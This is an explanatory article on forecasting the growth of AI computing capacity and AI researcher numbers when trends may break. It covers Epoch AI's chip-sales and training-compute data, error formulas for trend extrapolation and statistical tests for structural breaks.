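# Forecasting the supply of AI computing capacity and AI researchers when the trend is expected to change

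## What is forecast, and how little data there is

AI development uses two inputs that people can count, at least roughly. One is computing capacity, or "compute", which consists of the specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, used to train AI models, run experiments and run the finished models (inference). The other is research labour, the work of devising training methods, setting up experiments and interpreting the results. Until recently people did nearly all of that work, but AI systems now do some of it.

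Forecasters want to know how much AI computing capacity and how many AI researchers will be available in one, three or five years. Both have grown, compute extremely fast, and there are concrete reasons to expect the growth rates to change. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI research will be automated, lists limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. The data that could show how such limits affect growth go back only a few years.

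### Why people forecast them

Much of the demand for these forecasts comes from people who must commit money before they know how fast supply will grow. Chip factories, power lines and doctoral programmes take years to deliver results, so whoever pays for them has to assume a growth rate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that keeps public databases on AI, and most of the compute figures below come from it.

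Forecasts also matter to regulators, because some laws set compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and the number of models that will cross it in 2028 depends on how fast training compute grows until then. Epoch AI has projected that number from trends in the inputs.

People who model AI progress itself need both inputs, and their results inherit whatever they assume. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the "time horizon" of AI systems: the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. An appendix gives a version with compute and labour together. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

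g(T) = γ × [ (1 + r(1 − α)) × g(K) + r × α × g(L) ]

Here g(T), g(K) and g(L) are the growth rates of the time horizon, compute and human research labour. The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, r measures how much algorithmic progress comes from a given growth in research effort, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour in that effort. Their main forecast leaves out labour (α = 0) because they think compute for experiments is plausibly the bottleneck. The equation then becomes g(T) = γ(1 + r) × g(K), so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

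The model's forecast date for a one-month time horizon moves from 2029 to 2033 when it uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The paper acknowledges that the bottleneck assumption is contestable, and the model stops applying if AI labour starts to drive research without more compute. Still, the whole four-year delay comes from changing one input, the assumed path of spending.

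### Growth on a logarithmic scale

The growth rates in that equation are logarithmic. Equal ratios take up equal distances on a logarithmic axis, so a quantity that grows by the same factor every year makes a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. A yearly growth factor of G gives a log growth rate of ln G a year, or (ln G)/4 a quarter, and a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln G months.

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* fitted growth of 3.3x a year to quarterly chip sales from 2022 on, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that they had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. These rates correspond to doubling times of 7 months and 9 months. Over three years, sales would grow 36-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second.

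Logarithms also show how large a slowdown is. If growth slows from 6x to 2.5x a year, the log growth rate falls by almost half, from 0.45 to 0.23 a quarter.

### What "compute" can mean

When someone says that compute grows by so much a year, the figure may refer to any of several quantities.

The first candidate is the number of chips sold per quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the output of the large chip designers in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These peak rates are specifications on paper, and the choice of unit can change the growth rate a good deal. A November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI chips*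 was that capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6x in a year while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6x.

Total installed compute can be estimated from cumulative chip sales, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This can overstate installed compute, because some chips may still be waiting for a data centre and Epoch does not subtract retired chips, though it expects retirements to matter little while sales grow so fast.

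*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that compute per training run for the most notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010. This series is much longer than the others, but it also depends on how developers divide their chips and how long they let a run last. It can grow faster than chip sales for years, until single runs use a large share of all existing computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI companies* explains that this spending includes running expenses such as cloud rental but not the cost of building data centres. A company that rents pays every year for all the compute it uses, including what it already had, so its spending follows its total capacity more closely than its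 additions. Spending also understates the growth in operations when computing gets cheaper. Electrical power understates it too. OpenAI's fleet roughly tripled in power in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it roughly quadrupled each year in H100-equivalents, from 103,000 to 386,000 to 1.7 million.

### How the total can hide a slowdown

Sales per quarter are a flow, the amount added in a period, while installed compute is a stock, the total in use at a moment. When a flow has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the stock grows at that rate too, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster uses. After the flow's growth rate changes, the two can grow at different rates for years. In the invented example below, a country starts with 200 units of old capacity, and the growth of its yearly additions drops from 6x to 2.5x after year 2.

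| Year | Added in the year (flow) | Growth of the flow | Total at year's end (stock) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 200 | – |
| 1 | 20 | – | 220 | 1.10x |
| 2 | 120 | 6x | 340 | 1.55x |
| 3 | 300 | 2.5x | 640 | 1.88x |
| 4 | 750 | 2.5x | 1,390 | 2.17x |
| 5 | 1,875 | 2.5x | 3,265 | 2.35x |

Someone who followed only the stock would see its growth speed up every year and would miss the slowdown in the flow's growth in year 3. The stock grows faster next year than this year whenever the flow's growth next year exceeds the stock's growth this year. The stock grew 1.55x in year 2, so its growth still rose in year 3, even though the flow's growth fell sharply to 2.5x.

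The stock's growth can also slow late and gradually, after the flow's growth has already settled, which is closer to the present case. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that in 2025 the world's stock tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7x. If the flow now grew at a constant 2.5x, the stock would still grow 2.7x in 2026 and about 2.6x in 2027, so its growth would be slowing while the flow's growth held steady.

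Published figures sometimes confuse total computing capacity with quarterly sales. The headline of Epoch's January analysis gives 3.3x a year as the growth in total available capacity, but the regression behind that figure uses quarterly sales.

### How the compute series are built

No chip company regularly publishes how many AI chips it sells. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the AI computing revenue the company reports each quarter ($38.9 billion in its fiscal year 2024, $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025). It splits that revenue among chip models with the help of management's remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. For 2024, it estimates that the H100 and its successor, the H200, sold for $25,000 to $32,000 per chip.

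One good outside check on Epoch's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it was a little high on the older chips and about 15% low on the newer ones. This distorts the growth estimate more than a uniform error would, because it understates the most recent quarters in particular.

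The other makers' volumes are harder to estimate. Epoch estimates Google's purchases from the accounts of Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, and from a model of production costs. For Amazon it has one disclosure of volumes plus evidence about large data centres, and for Huawei it relies on outside analysts. Most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5x either way, while a series growing 2.5x a year rises only 1.26x in a quarter. Part of the error probably repeats from one quarter to the next (an assumed price that is too high in spring is likely too high in summer) and cancels out when the growth rate is calculated. The quarterly intervals do not show how large that part is.

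Some of the movement in the data comes from the way Epoch assembled it. Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch converts them by spreading sales evenly over time, which makes the date of any change in trend less precise. Where Epoch has only yearly or half-yearly estimates, it assigns the same figure to each quarter in the period. The January table lists 125,000 Trainium2 chips for Amazon in every quarter of 2024 and 425,000 in the first quarter of 2025, but sales did not necessarily triple that January.

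The data also cover more companies over time. Nvidia's figures start in 2022 and Google's at the end of that year, while AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter only in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch judges the effect on its growth estimate to be minimal because those three made up less than 10% of production at that point. That is right for the cumulative total, of which they made up about 9% in the January table, but they accounted for about 25% of that quarter's sales. With them added, recorded sales jumped 73% that quarter, while sales by Nvidia and Google alone grew 30%. If the three had held the same share before 2024, the fitted growth rate would fall from 3.3x to about 3x a year. Epoch believes their earlier share was smaller, so the true correction is probably smaller as well.

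There are eighteen quarterly data points from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2026, and only the last ten cover all the main makers. There is even less data on individual companies. The database behind the spending figures holds 14 records of compute spending across 11 companies, according to Epoch AI's documentation, and Epoch leaves four of them out of its charts. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues estimated yearly research compute for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch's data. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips the company used, at what prices, and how fully it used them.

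### Counting researchers

The supply of researchers has the same problem of several measures under one name, and here they do not even share a population.

Doctorates are the easiest to count. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers PhD-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada. A fixed group of 63 departments awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in the latest year, 50.6% more than five years earlier. At that rate, 8.5% a year, the number takes more than eight years to double, while compute doubles in months. The trend has only six yearly points, because the association recently switched from adding up all responding departments to following a fixed group. The graduates come from all of computer science, so many never work on AI. The number of graduates also reflects admissions several years earlier. New enrolment in the same group peaked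 at 1,714 in 2021 and was 1,446 in 2025, even as the number of doctorates set a record.

Counts of authors are much broader. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses figures for AI authors and inventors that ThePrint (2026) traces to Zeki, a talent analytics firm. According to ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026), there are 220,520 such people in the United States and 50,460 in India. The Stanford report also finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. That figure measures migration, but a forecaster of the world's supply could mistake it for a fall in the number of researchers.

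The number of staff at the leading AI companies is the closest measure of how many people build the strongest models, but it also has the poorest data. Epoch AI has 51 staff counts in total for the 11 companies it covers. The counts include OpenAI's support staff but cover only the main AI division at Google. Epoch AI warns that companies also differ in how much work they send to outside contractors.

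### Breaks, shocks and the forecaster's position

In forecasting, a regime is a period in which a series grows by one stable rule. The flow column of the invented table has two regimes, with growth of 6x a year and then 2.5x a year. The lasting change from one to the other is a structural break, or regime change.

Suppose instead that additions in year 3 were only 300 because a factory burned down, and the owner rebuilt it and caught up with all the delayed orders within a year. Additions would return to the old trend line in year 4, at 4,320. This is a temporary shock, a departure from the trend that fades and leaves later growth unchanged.

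The forecast origin is the date of a forecast, which may use no data from after that date. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. With the origin at the end of year 3 and a horizon of two years, a forecaster must predict the additions of year 5 from those of years 1 to 3, which were 20, 120 and 300. Three forecasters can use these data correctly and reach different predictions. One who reads year 3 as a break, and assumes that the new growth rate lasts, predicts 1,875. One who reads it as a shock, and expects additions to return to the old trend line, predicts 25,920. One who starts from 300 and applies the geometric mean of the two growth rates predicts 4,500.

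Real series have more than three points, but they are also noisy, and a forecaster has to use them to estimate how fast the series grows, whether that rate has already changed, and whether it will change again. Even the growth rate is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval around its estimate of 3.3x a year was 2.7x to 4.1x, which compounds to between a 20-fold and a 69-fold increase over three years. That interval also assumes there was no break in the trend.

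Allowing for a break means estimating the current rate from the later points only, which makes the estimate less precise. The error in the slope of a straight line is roughly inversely proportional to the number of points raised to the power 1.5, so with the same noise, using only the last ten of eighteen quarters makes the growth rate about 2.4 times as uncertain. A forecaster cannot date the next break in advance from the sales figures, and has to rely on other sources, such as factory capacity, budgets or the judgement of people in the industry.

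## The case for extending the long-run trend

Sales figures cannot show when the trend will next break, so a forecaster can instead measure the growth rate over a long period and assume that it continues until the data show otherwise. Epoch AI has defended this approach for training compute. In a 2024 study, it found growth of 4x to 5x a year and recommended that figure as a baseline for the future, "before taking into account additional considerations such as possible bottlenecks or speed-ups". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch published in September 2025, extends the same growth to the end of the decade. On that path, training the largest model of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ operations, which is 1,000 times as many as the largest model of 2025 took and more than the largest AI cluster of 2020 could have performed in 3,000 years.

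### Why Epoch trusts the long-run rate

One reason is that several ways of measuring training compute give similar answers. The 2024 study, with data up to May 2024, estimated these rates:

| Models counted | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | since 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest models at any time | since 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest language models at any time | since mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
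| OpenAI's largest models | since 2017 | 5x | 3x to 10x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | since 2012 | 5x | 4x to 6x |
| Meta's largest models | since 2015 | 7x | 5x to 10x |

The agreement among the six rows is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be, because the rows share models. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the two largest models with estimates at the time, are both in the first three rows, and each of the next two rows includes one of them. The second and third rows also start after slowdowns that Epoch located with statistical break tests. Over their whole periods, those two groups grew 5.3x and about 10x a year. The figure of 4x to 5x therefore depends partly on excluding the data from before the slowdowns.

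Epoch also argues that a long-run average already reflects many past shocks. Training compute has grown about 4x a year since 2010, a period that includes the 2017 arrival of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. If an innovation of that size did not disturb the trend, Epoch considers it unlikely that another will within five years. In 2022 Epoch estimated growth of about 4x a year, and training compute for models released after that study grew 4.4x a year. But the interval around the 4.4x estimate ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, so the data cannot rule out a large slowdown or acceleration.

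The remaining reason to extend the trend is that developers have often found ways around the limits people feared. *AI in 2030* examines the limits people fear now: money, data, chips, electricity and the delays in communication between chips. Human-written public text could run out before 2030, but developers can turn to images and video, which might enlarge the stock of data tenfold or more, or to data that models generate. By one estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens (fragments of words) of human-made data in the reasoning training of its R1 model, and got trillions of generated tokens from them.

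Electricity looks harder, since a single training run in 2030 could draw about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants produce. But a run can now be spread over several data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. A cluster for the largest model of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of the United States' yearly output. Revenue at the leading AI companies had been growing about 3x a year, and Epoch judged that existing spending plans were enough to keep the trend going until 2028.

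Epoch finds no single limit that clearly stops the trend before 2030. That judgement considers each limit separately, but the trend continues only if none of them binds. If there were five limits, each with an independent 85% chance of not binding by 2030, the chance that none would bind would be only 44%. The real limits are linked, since enthusiastic investors also pay for power plants and chip factories, so the true figure would probably be higher than this calculation gives. Still, Epoch's finding supports the baseline less than it first seems to.

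### The random walk with drift

A forecaster who extends a trend also needs to know how far off the forecast is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for the likely error in forecasts of technology costs, using a model called the random walk with drift. The same formula applies to any series that grows or shrinks by a roughly steady factor.

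Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of the series in quarter t. The model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average log growth rate per quarter, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation s. With s = 0.2, a typical quarter is about 20% above or below what steady growth would give.

In this model, a shock permanently changes the level of the series but not its growth rate. If a fire cuts chip output by 20%, output then grows at the old rate from the lower level and never returns to the old trend line. The model's shocks are therefore intermediate between a temporary shock and a structural break. The forecaster who predicted 4,500 units for the invented country used this model.

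To make a forecast at quarter t, the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m changes. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

estimated μ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

The forecast for h quarters ahead adds h times this estimate to the latest value. What actually happens is that the series adds h times the true μ, plus h new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

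error = h × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of h future shocks

Each future shock has variance s², so their sum has variance h × s². The estimated drift is an average over m past shocks, so its variance is s²/m, and multiplying the drift by h multiplies the variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add up:

error variance = s² × (h + h²/m)

Suppose that s = 0.2 and that there are ten past changes, about as many as the chip sales data contain since they began to cover all the main makers. For a forecast eight quarters ahead, the bracket is 8 + 64/10 = 14.4. The variance is 0.04 × 14.4 = 0.576, so the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is 0.76. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of e^0.76, or about 2.1. If the estimated growth is 2.5x a year, the central forecast for two years ahead is a 6-fold increase. The range of one standard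 deviation either way runs from 3-fold to 13-fold, and about one outcome in three should fall outside it.

For 20 quarters the bracket is 20 + 400/10 = 60, and one standard deviation is a factor of 4.7. The central forecast is a 98-fold increase, and one standard deviation either side gives a range from 21-fold to 460-fold. Two thirds of the variance now comes from not knowing the growth rate, because that part grows with the square of the horizon, while the part from shocks grows in proportion to the horizon.

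The best statistical argument for using a long history is that only more past changes can shrink the h²/m term. With 60 quarterly changes, or fifteen years of data, the factor at 20 quarters would fall from 4.7 to 2.8. But the formula assumes that μ stayed the same throughout. If μ changed halfway, fifteen years of data would give a precise estimate of a growth rate that no longer applies.

### How the model did on 53 technologies

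Farmer and Lafond tested the model on yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each one, they picked a past year, used only the six most recent costs up to that year (five changes), and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible year gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what it predicts. The main cause was that shocks tend to come in runs, so one year of unusually fast progress often follows another. The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same few changes, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3), or 9/7 when m is 10. If both effects carried over to the compute example, the factor of 2.1 at eight quarters would become 3.4 and the factor of 4.7 at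 20 quarters would become 12.

The errors in Farmer and Lafond's technology forecasts fell as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16, roughly as they would if growth rates were constant. Some of the technologies went through structural breaks, and the measured errors include their effects. They conclude that such breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast".

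Their sample favours that conclusion somewhat. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs did not show a statistically significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which ones to drop. Beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slower than forecast.

Chip sales also change much faster than most of the costs in the sample, which fell by roughly 10% a year or less. The costs that fell faster had noisier paths. If that relation between speed and noise held for chip sales growing 2.5x a year, s would be about 0.36 a quarter instead of 0.2, and one standard deviation at eight quarters would be a factor of 3.9 even before the other corrections.

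Forecasters can also predict progress from one of its causes instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production. When one method predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. This favours the simpler method. But the two give almost the same forecast whenever production grows steadily, so the comparison is much less informative about what happens when production growth changes.

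### Epoch's backward test

Epoch's 2024 study included its own test, which extended GPT-3's training compute (3 × 10²³ operations, released by OpenAI in May 2020) at a constant rate to the release dates of GPT-4 (March 2023) and Gemini Ultra (December 2023). The 4x and 5x rows below are Epoch's. The 3x and 7x rows apply the same arithmetic to the range of rates Epoch found in pre-GPT-3 data. All figures are in units of 10²⁵ operations.

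| Growth a year from GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4x | 1 | 4 |
| 5x | 3 | 8 |
| 7x | 7 | 29 |
| Epoch's estimate of the actual compute | 2 | 5 |

Extending the trend at 4x per year predicts GPT-4's training compute to within a factor of two, and Gemini Ultra's more closely. But the 4x to 5x rate was estimated from data that included both models, so the test is partly circular. Epoch had published a figure of about 4x in 2022, before either model came out, which reduces this problem, although the same work found slower growth among the largest models.

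The fairest version of the test uses only what a forecaster could have known in mid-2020, when the rate was 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. Epoch describes the resulting projection as significantly more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with both models. After only three and a half years, the top of the range for Gemini Ultra is 20 times the bottom, so a forecaster would have had little idea where in the range the right answer lay.

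xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it can be used to test the trend on data that the 2024 study could not have fitted. According to Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings, Grok 4's training run is the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Extending GPT-3's compute to July 2025 gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 4x a year and 11 × 10²⁶ at 5x, so the actual figure lies between the two.

Epoch AI's current position is close to its 2024 one. Epoch's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and its 2026 summary gives an interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch still expects the trends behind this growth to continue through 2030, even though it reports on the same page that growth in chip sales has fallen from about 6x in 2023 to 2.5x a year.

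The data behind the 5x figure are becoming thinner, though, because most large developers keep their training compute secret. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would imply a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations by the middle of 2026, nearly three times Grok 4's, but no run of that size was publicly known by then. Developers may have done such runs privately. However, on 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

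backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, drew a reply from Vladimir Nesov, who pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models could still have used more. But Nesov also halved an earlier estimate of the hardware behind one family of Claude models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. If outsiders have overestimated other recent models in the same way, the latest part of the trend is flatter than the published rate.

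### A trend has no term for its own limits

The main objection to extending a trend is that the formula has no term that could end it. The random walk with drift gives a range of forecasts for any horizon, but the range always centres on the old growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues observe that compute grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 but consider it unclear whether that can last through 2030.

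Besides forecasting costs, Farmer and Lafond's paper mentions that simply extending solar energy's growth would bring it to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar power is nowhere near that share. The price of a solar panel can fall for decades without reaching a limit, but grids, land and demand limit how many panels are installed. Compute forecasts are also forecasts of quantities, so similar limits could apply to them.

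Epoch's own figures imply a limit of this kind. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it lasted. *AI in 2030* projected that installed compute would grow 2.3x a year, or 64-fold in five years, while training compute would grow about 4x a year, or 1,000-fold. If runs do not get longer, the largest one in 2030 would then need about 39% of the world's AI compute. If training compute grew 5x a year, it would need 121%, which is impossible. If installed compute instead grows 2.6x a year, which is closer to recent estimates, the two shares are 21% and 66%. So training compute can probably keep growing 4x a year until 2030, but not for many years after that unless installed compute grows faster.

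The length of training runs has a limit as well. Epoch AI calculated that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. At the past pace, training runs for the leading models would reach nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training compute would slow from 4x a year to between 2.5x and 3x.

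Epoch replies that forecasters should start from the baseline and then adjust it for known causes. *AI in 2030* lists the causes Epoch finds most credible: a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI that takes over much of the research itself, which could speed up growth. This approach makes forecasts easier to check, because anyone who departs from the baseline has to name a cause and estimate its effect.

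Training length shows how hard the adjustment can be. *AI in 2030* noted reports that runs had settled at about two months, far short of the nine-month limit. It still forecast 4x to 5x, on the assumption that developers would make up the difference with larger clusters. That may be right, but the historical growth rate cannot show whether it is, so a forecaster has to look at what companies plan to build.

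Those plans point to a modest slowdown at OpenAI. The company expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow about 2.5x a year, down from 3x between 2023 and 2025. Over two years, it would grow about 6-fold instead of 9-fold, a difference of a factor of 1.4. With the noise assumed in the worked example, the ordinary error of a two-year forecast is a factor of 2.1, so a forecaster who missed this slowdown would probably not notice the mistake.

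## The case for finding the break and forecasting from the new trend

If the growth rate has already changed, including data from before the change can make a forecast worse. Suppose a series grew 6x a year for ten quarters and has grown 2.5x a year for the ten quarters since. A forecaster who averages all twenty quarterly changes gets 3.9x a year, which matches neither period. Over five years, the series would grow 870-fold at that rate but 98-fold at 2.5x a year, so the forecast will be about nine times too high if the new rate lasts.

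Using only the last ten changes removes this error but makes the forecast less precise. With noise of 0.2 a quarter, as in the random walk example, one standard deviation of the five-year error rises from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 4.7. That loss of precision is small compared with a ninefold error, although older data can still be worth keeping when the break is small.

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) cites work by Clements and Hendry, who regard breaks as the main source of forecast failure, and by Stock and Watson, who found instability in most of a large set of macroeconomic series. The usual remedy, which the econometrician Bruce Hansen recommended in his 2012 lectures *Structural Breaks*, is to test for a break, estimate its date and fit the model to the data after it. Hansen warned that there was "no good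 theory" of how to forecast in the presence of breaks, but thought that this rule worked about as well as more complicated ones.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, applies when the forecaster already has a candidate date, such as the day an export ban took effect. The forecaster fits one growth rate to the whole series, then fits separate rates before and after the date. For each version, SSE is the sum of the squared differences between the data and the fitted values. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

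F = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k] / [SSE₂ / (n − m)]

SSE₁ is the sum of squared errors with a single rate, and SSE₂ is the sum with two rates. There are n observations, k parameters that may change at the break, and m parameters in the version with a break.

In the example with twenty quarterly changes, typical values are SSE₁ = 0.96 and SSE₂ = 0.72. Only the growth rate changes, and the version with a break has two parameters, so F = 0.24 / (0.72/18) = 6.0. If the growth rate never changed, F would exceed 4.4 only about 5% of the time in a sample this small (the threshold is 3.8 in a large sample), so the forecaster can conclude that there was a break.

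### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date of the break in advance. According to a short history by the statistics software maker EViews, in 1960 Richard Quandt suggested calculating F at every possible date and taking the largest value. But the largest of many F values will often be high by chance even when nothing has changed, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single known date. Donald Andrews worked out how much higher in 1993.

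*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a corrected table of 5% thresholds for a break. When one parameter can change, the threshold is 3.79 for a single date in the middle of the sample, 8.68 for a search of the middle 70%, and 9.71 for a search of the middle 90%. When two parameters can change, it rises from 5.97 for the single date to 11.72 for the middle 70%.

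The F of 6.0 is above 3.79 but below 8.68, so the twenty numbers are enough evidence of a break if the forecaster had the date beforehand, but not if the forecaster found it by searching. Someone who notices a slowdown on a chart and then looks for an event to explain it has also searched, so the higher threshold applies.

Andrews's thresholds are for large samples, and in small ones they produce too many false alarms. Hansen tested a model of American economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, about 200 observations, with seven parameters that could change. The test statistic was 27, and Andrews's theory puts the probability of a value that large at only 0.8% if there is no break. When Hansen simulated many series without a break, about 10.6% produced a statistic that large, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant. Most AI series have about a tenth as many observations.

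The thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample, which calendar time does not, because it keeps increasing. Forecasters who fit lines to the level of a series, instead of averaging its quarterly changes, therefore have to simulate thresholds for their own case.

### More than one break

A series may have more than one break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the standard way to estimate how many breaks there are and when they happened. For a given number of breaks, the method picks the dates that minimise the total SSE over all segments. Trying every combination of dates would take very long with many breaks, but a series of 20 points has only 210 possible segments, so a computer can calculate the SSE of each segment once and use those values to find the best combination.

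To choose the number of breaks, the forecaster tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit significantly. The method allows some parameters to stay constant, so the forecaster can estimate a seasonal pattern from the full history while letting the growth rate change. An earlier version of the article, Bai and Perron (1995), lists forecasting among the method's uses, on the grounds that the most recent regime may predict better than the whole sample.

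A growth series can have a kinked trend, in which the lines before and after the break meet at the break date and only the growth rate changes, or a discontinuous trend, in which the level can also jump. *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (2025) points out that the standard algorithm does not require the lines to meet, so a kinked trend needs a modified version. The two shapes can give different growth rates for the same recent data.

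### Choosing between models with the BIC

Forecasters who want to compare several shapes at once often use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. It rewards a close fit and penalises every additional parameter:

BIC = n × ln(SSE/n) + p × ln n

p is the number of parameters, and the preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. With 20 observations, each parameter adds ln 20, or about 3 points, to the BIC. In the example, cutting SSE from 0.96 to 0.72 lowers the first term by 5.75. If the forecaster knew the break date in advance, the break adds one parameter and the BIC falls by about 2.8. If the date came from a search, it counts as a second parameter and the BIC rises by 0.2. The BIC and the two thresholds give the same conclusions in this example.

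The method works much better with long series that have little noise. Contaldi (2026) applied it to the number of papers posted each month on arXiv, a server where scientists share their work before publication, over the 201 months from January 2010 to September 2026. In the years before the break, the counts typically strayed only about 5% from the fitted trend. Allowing one kink after the pandemic lowered the BIC by 83, and allowing another lowered it by a further 41. The later kink falls between December 2025 and February 2026, the range of dates whose BIC is within 2 points of the best one.

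Neighbouring months tend to deviate in the same direction, so 201 months contain less information than 201 independent observations. Contaldi corrected for this by reducing n to about 131, which shrank the two improvements to 52 and 25, both still large. But adding the later kink to the model moved the date of the earlier one from the turn of 2022–2023 to mid-2022, and Contaldi could not distinguish the earlier kink from the recovery after the pandemic.

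### Epoch's search for a break in training compute

The 2024 study by Epoch AI, whose growth rates for training compute are the usual baseline, also looked for changes in those rates. It compared a simple exponential, a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. For the kinked and discontinuous fits, Epoch chose the break date with the lowest BIC among dates with at least ten AI models on each side.

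Epoch measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap. It drew 1,000 samples from its list of models with replacement, so some models appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all. It then refitted every shape to each sample. The spread of the results gives intervals for the growth rate and the break date.

The clearest result is for "frontier" models, which Epoch defined as the ten largest by training compute at the time of their release. The table shows the fits with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind. BIC values can be compared only within a column.

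| Shape | BIC without AlphaGo | Latest growth a year | BIC with AlphaGo | Latest growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 222.4 | 5.3x | 239.3 | 5.3x |
| Kinked | 201.5 | 4.2x | 201.4 | 3.3x |
| Discontinuous | 203.2 | 4.8x | 195.1 | 4.4x |
| Hyperbolic | 261.6 | – | 276.1 | – |

When the AlphaGo systems are excluded, the kinked trend's BIC is 21 points lower than the simple trend's, and it was lower in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. After the kink, the trend grows 4.2x a year, which is the rate Epoch reports for the period since 2018. The best estimate of the kink's date is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch labels that interval 80% in one place and 90% in another.

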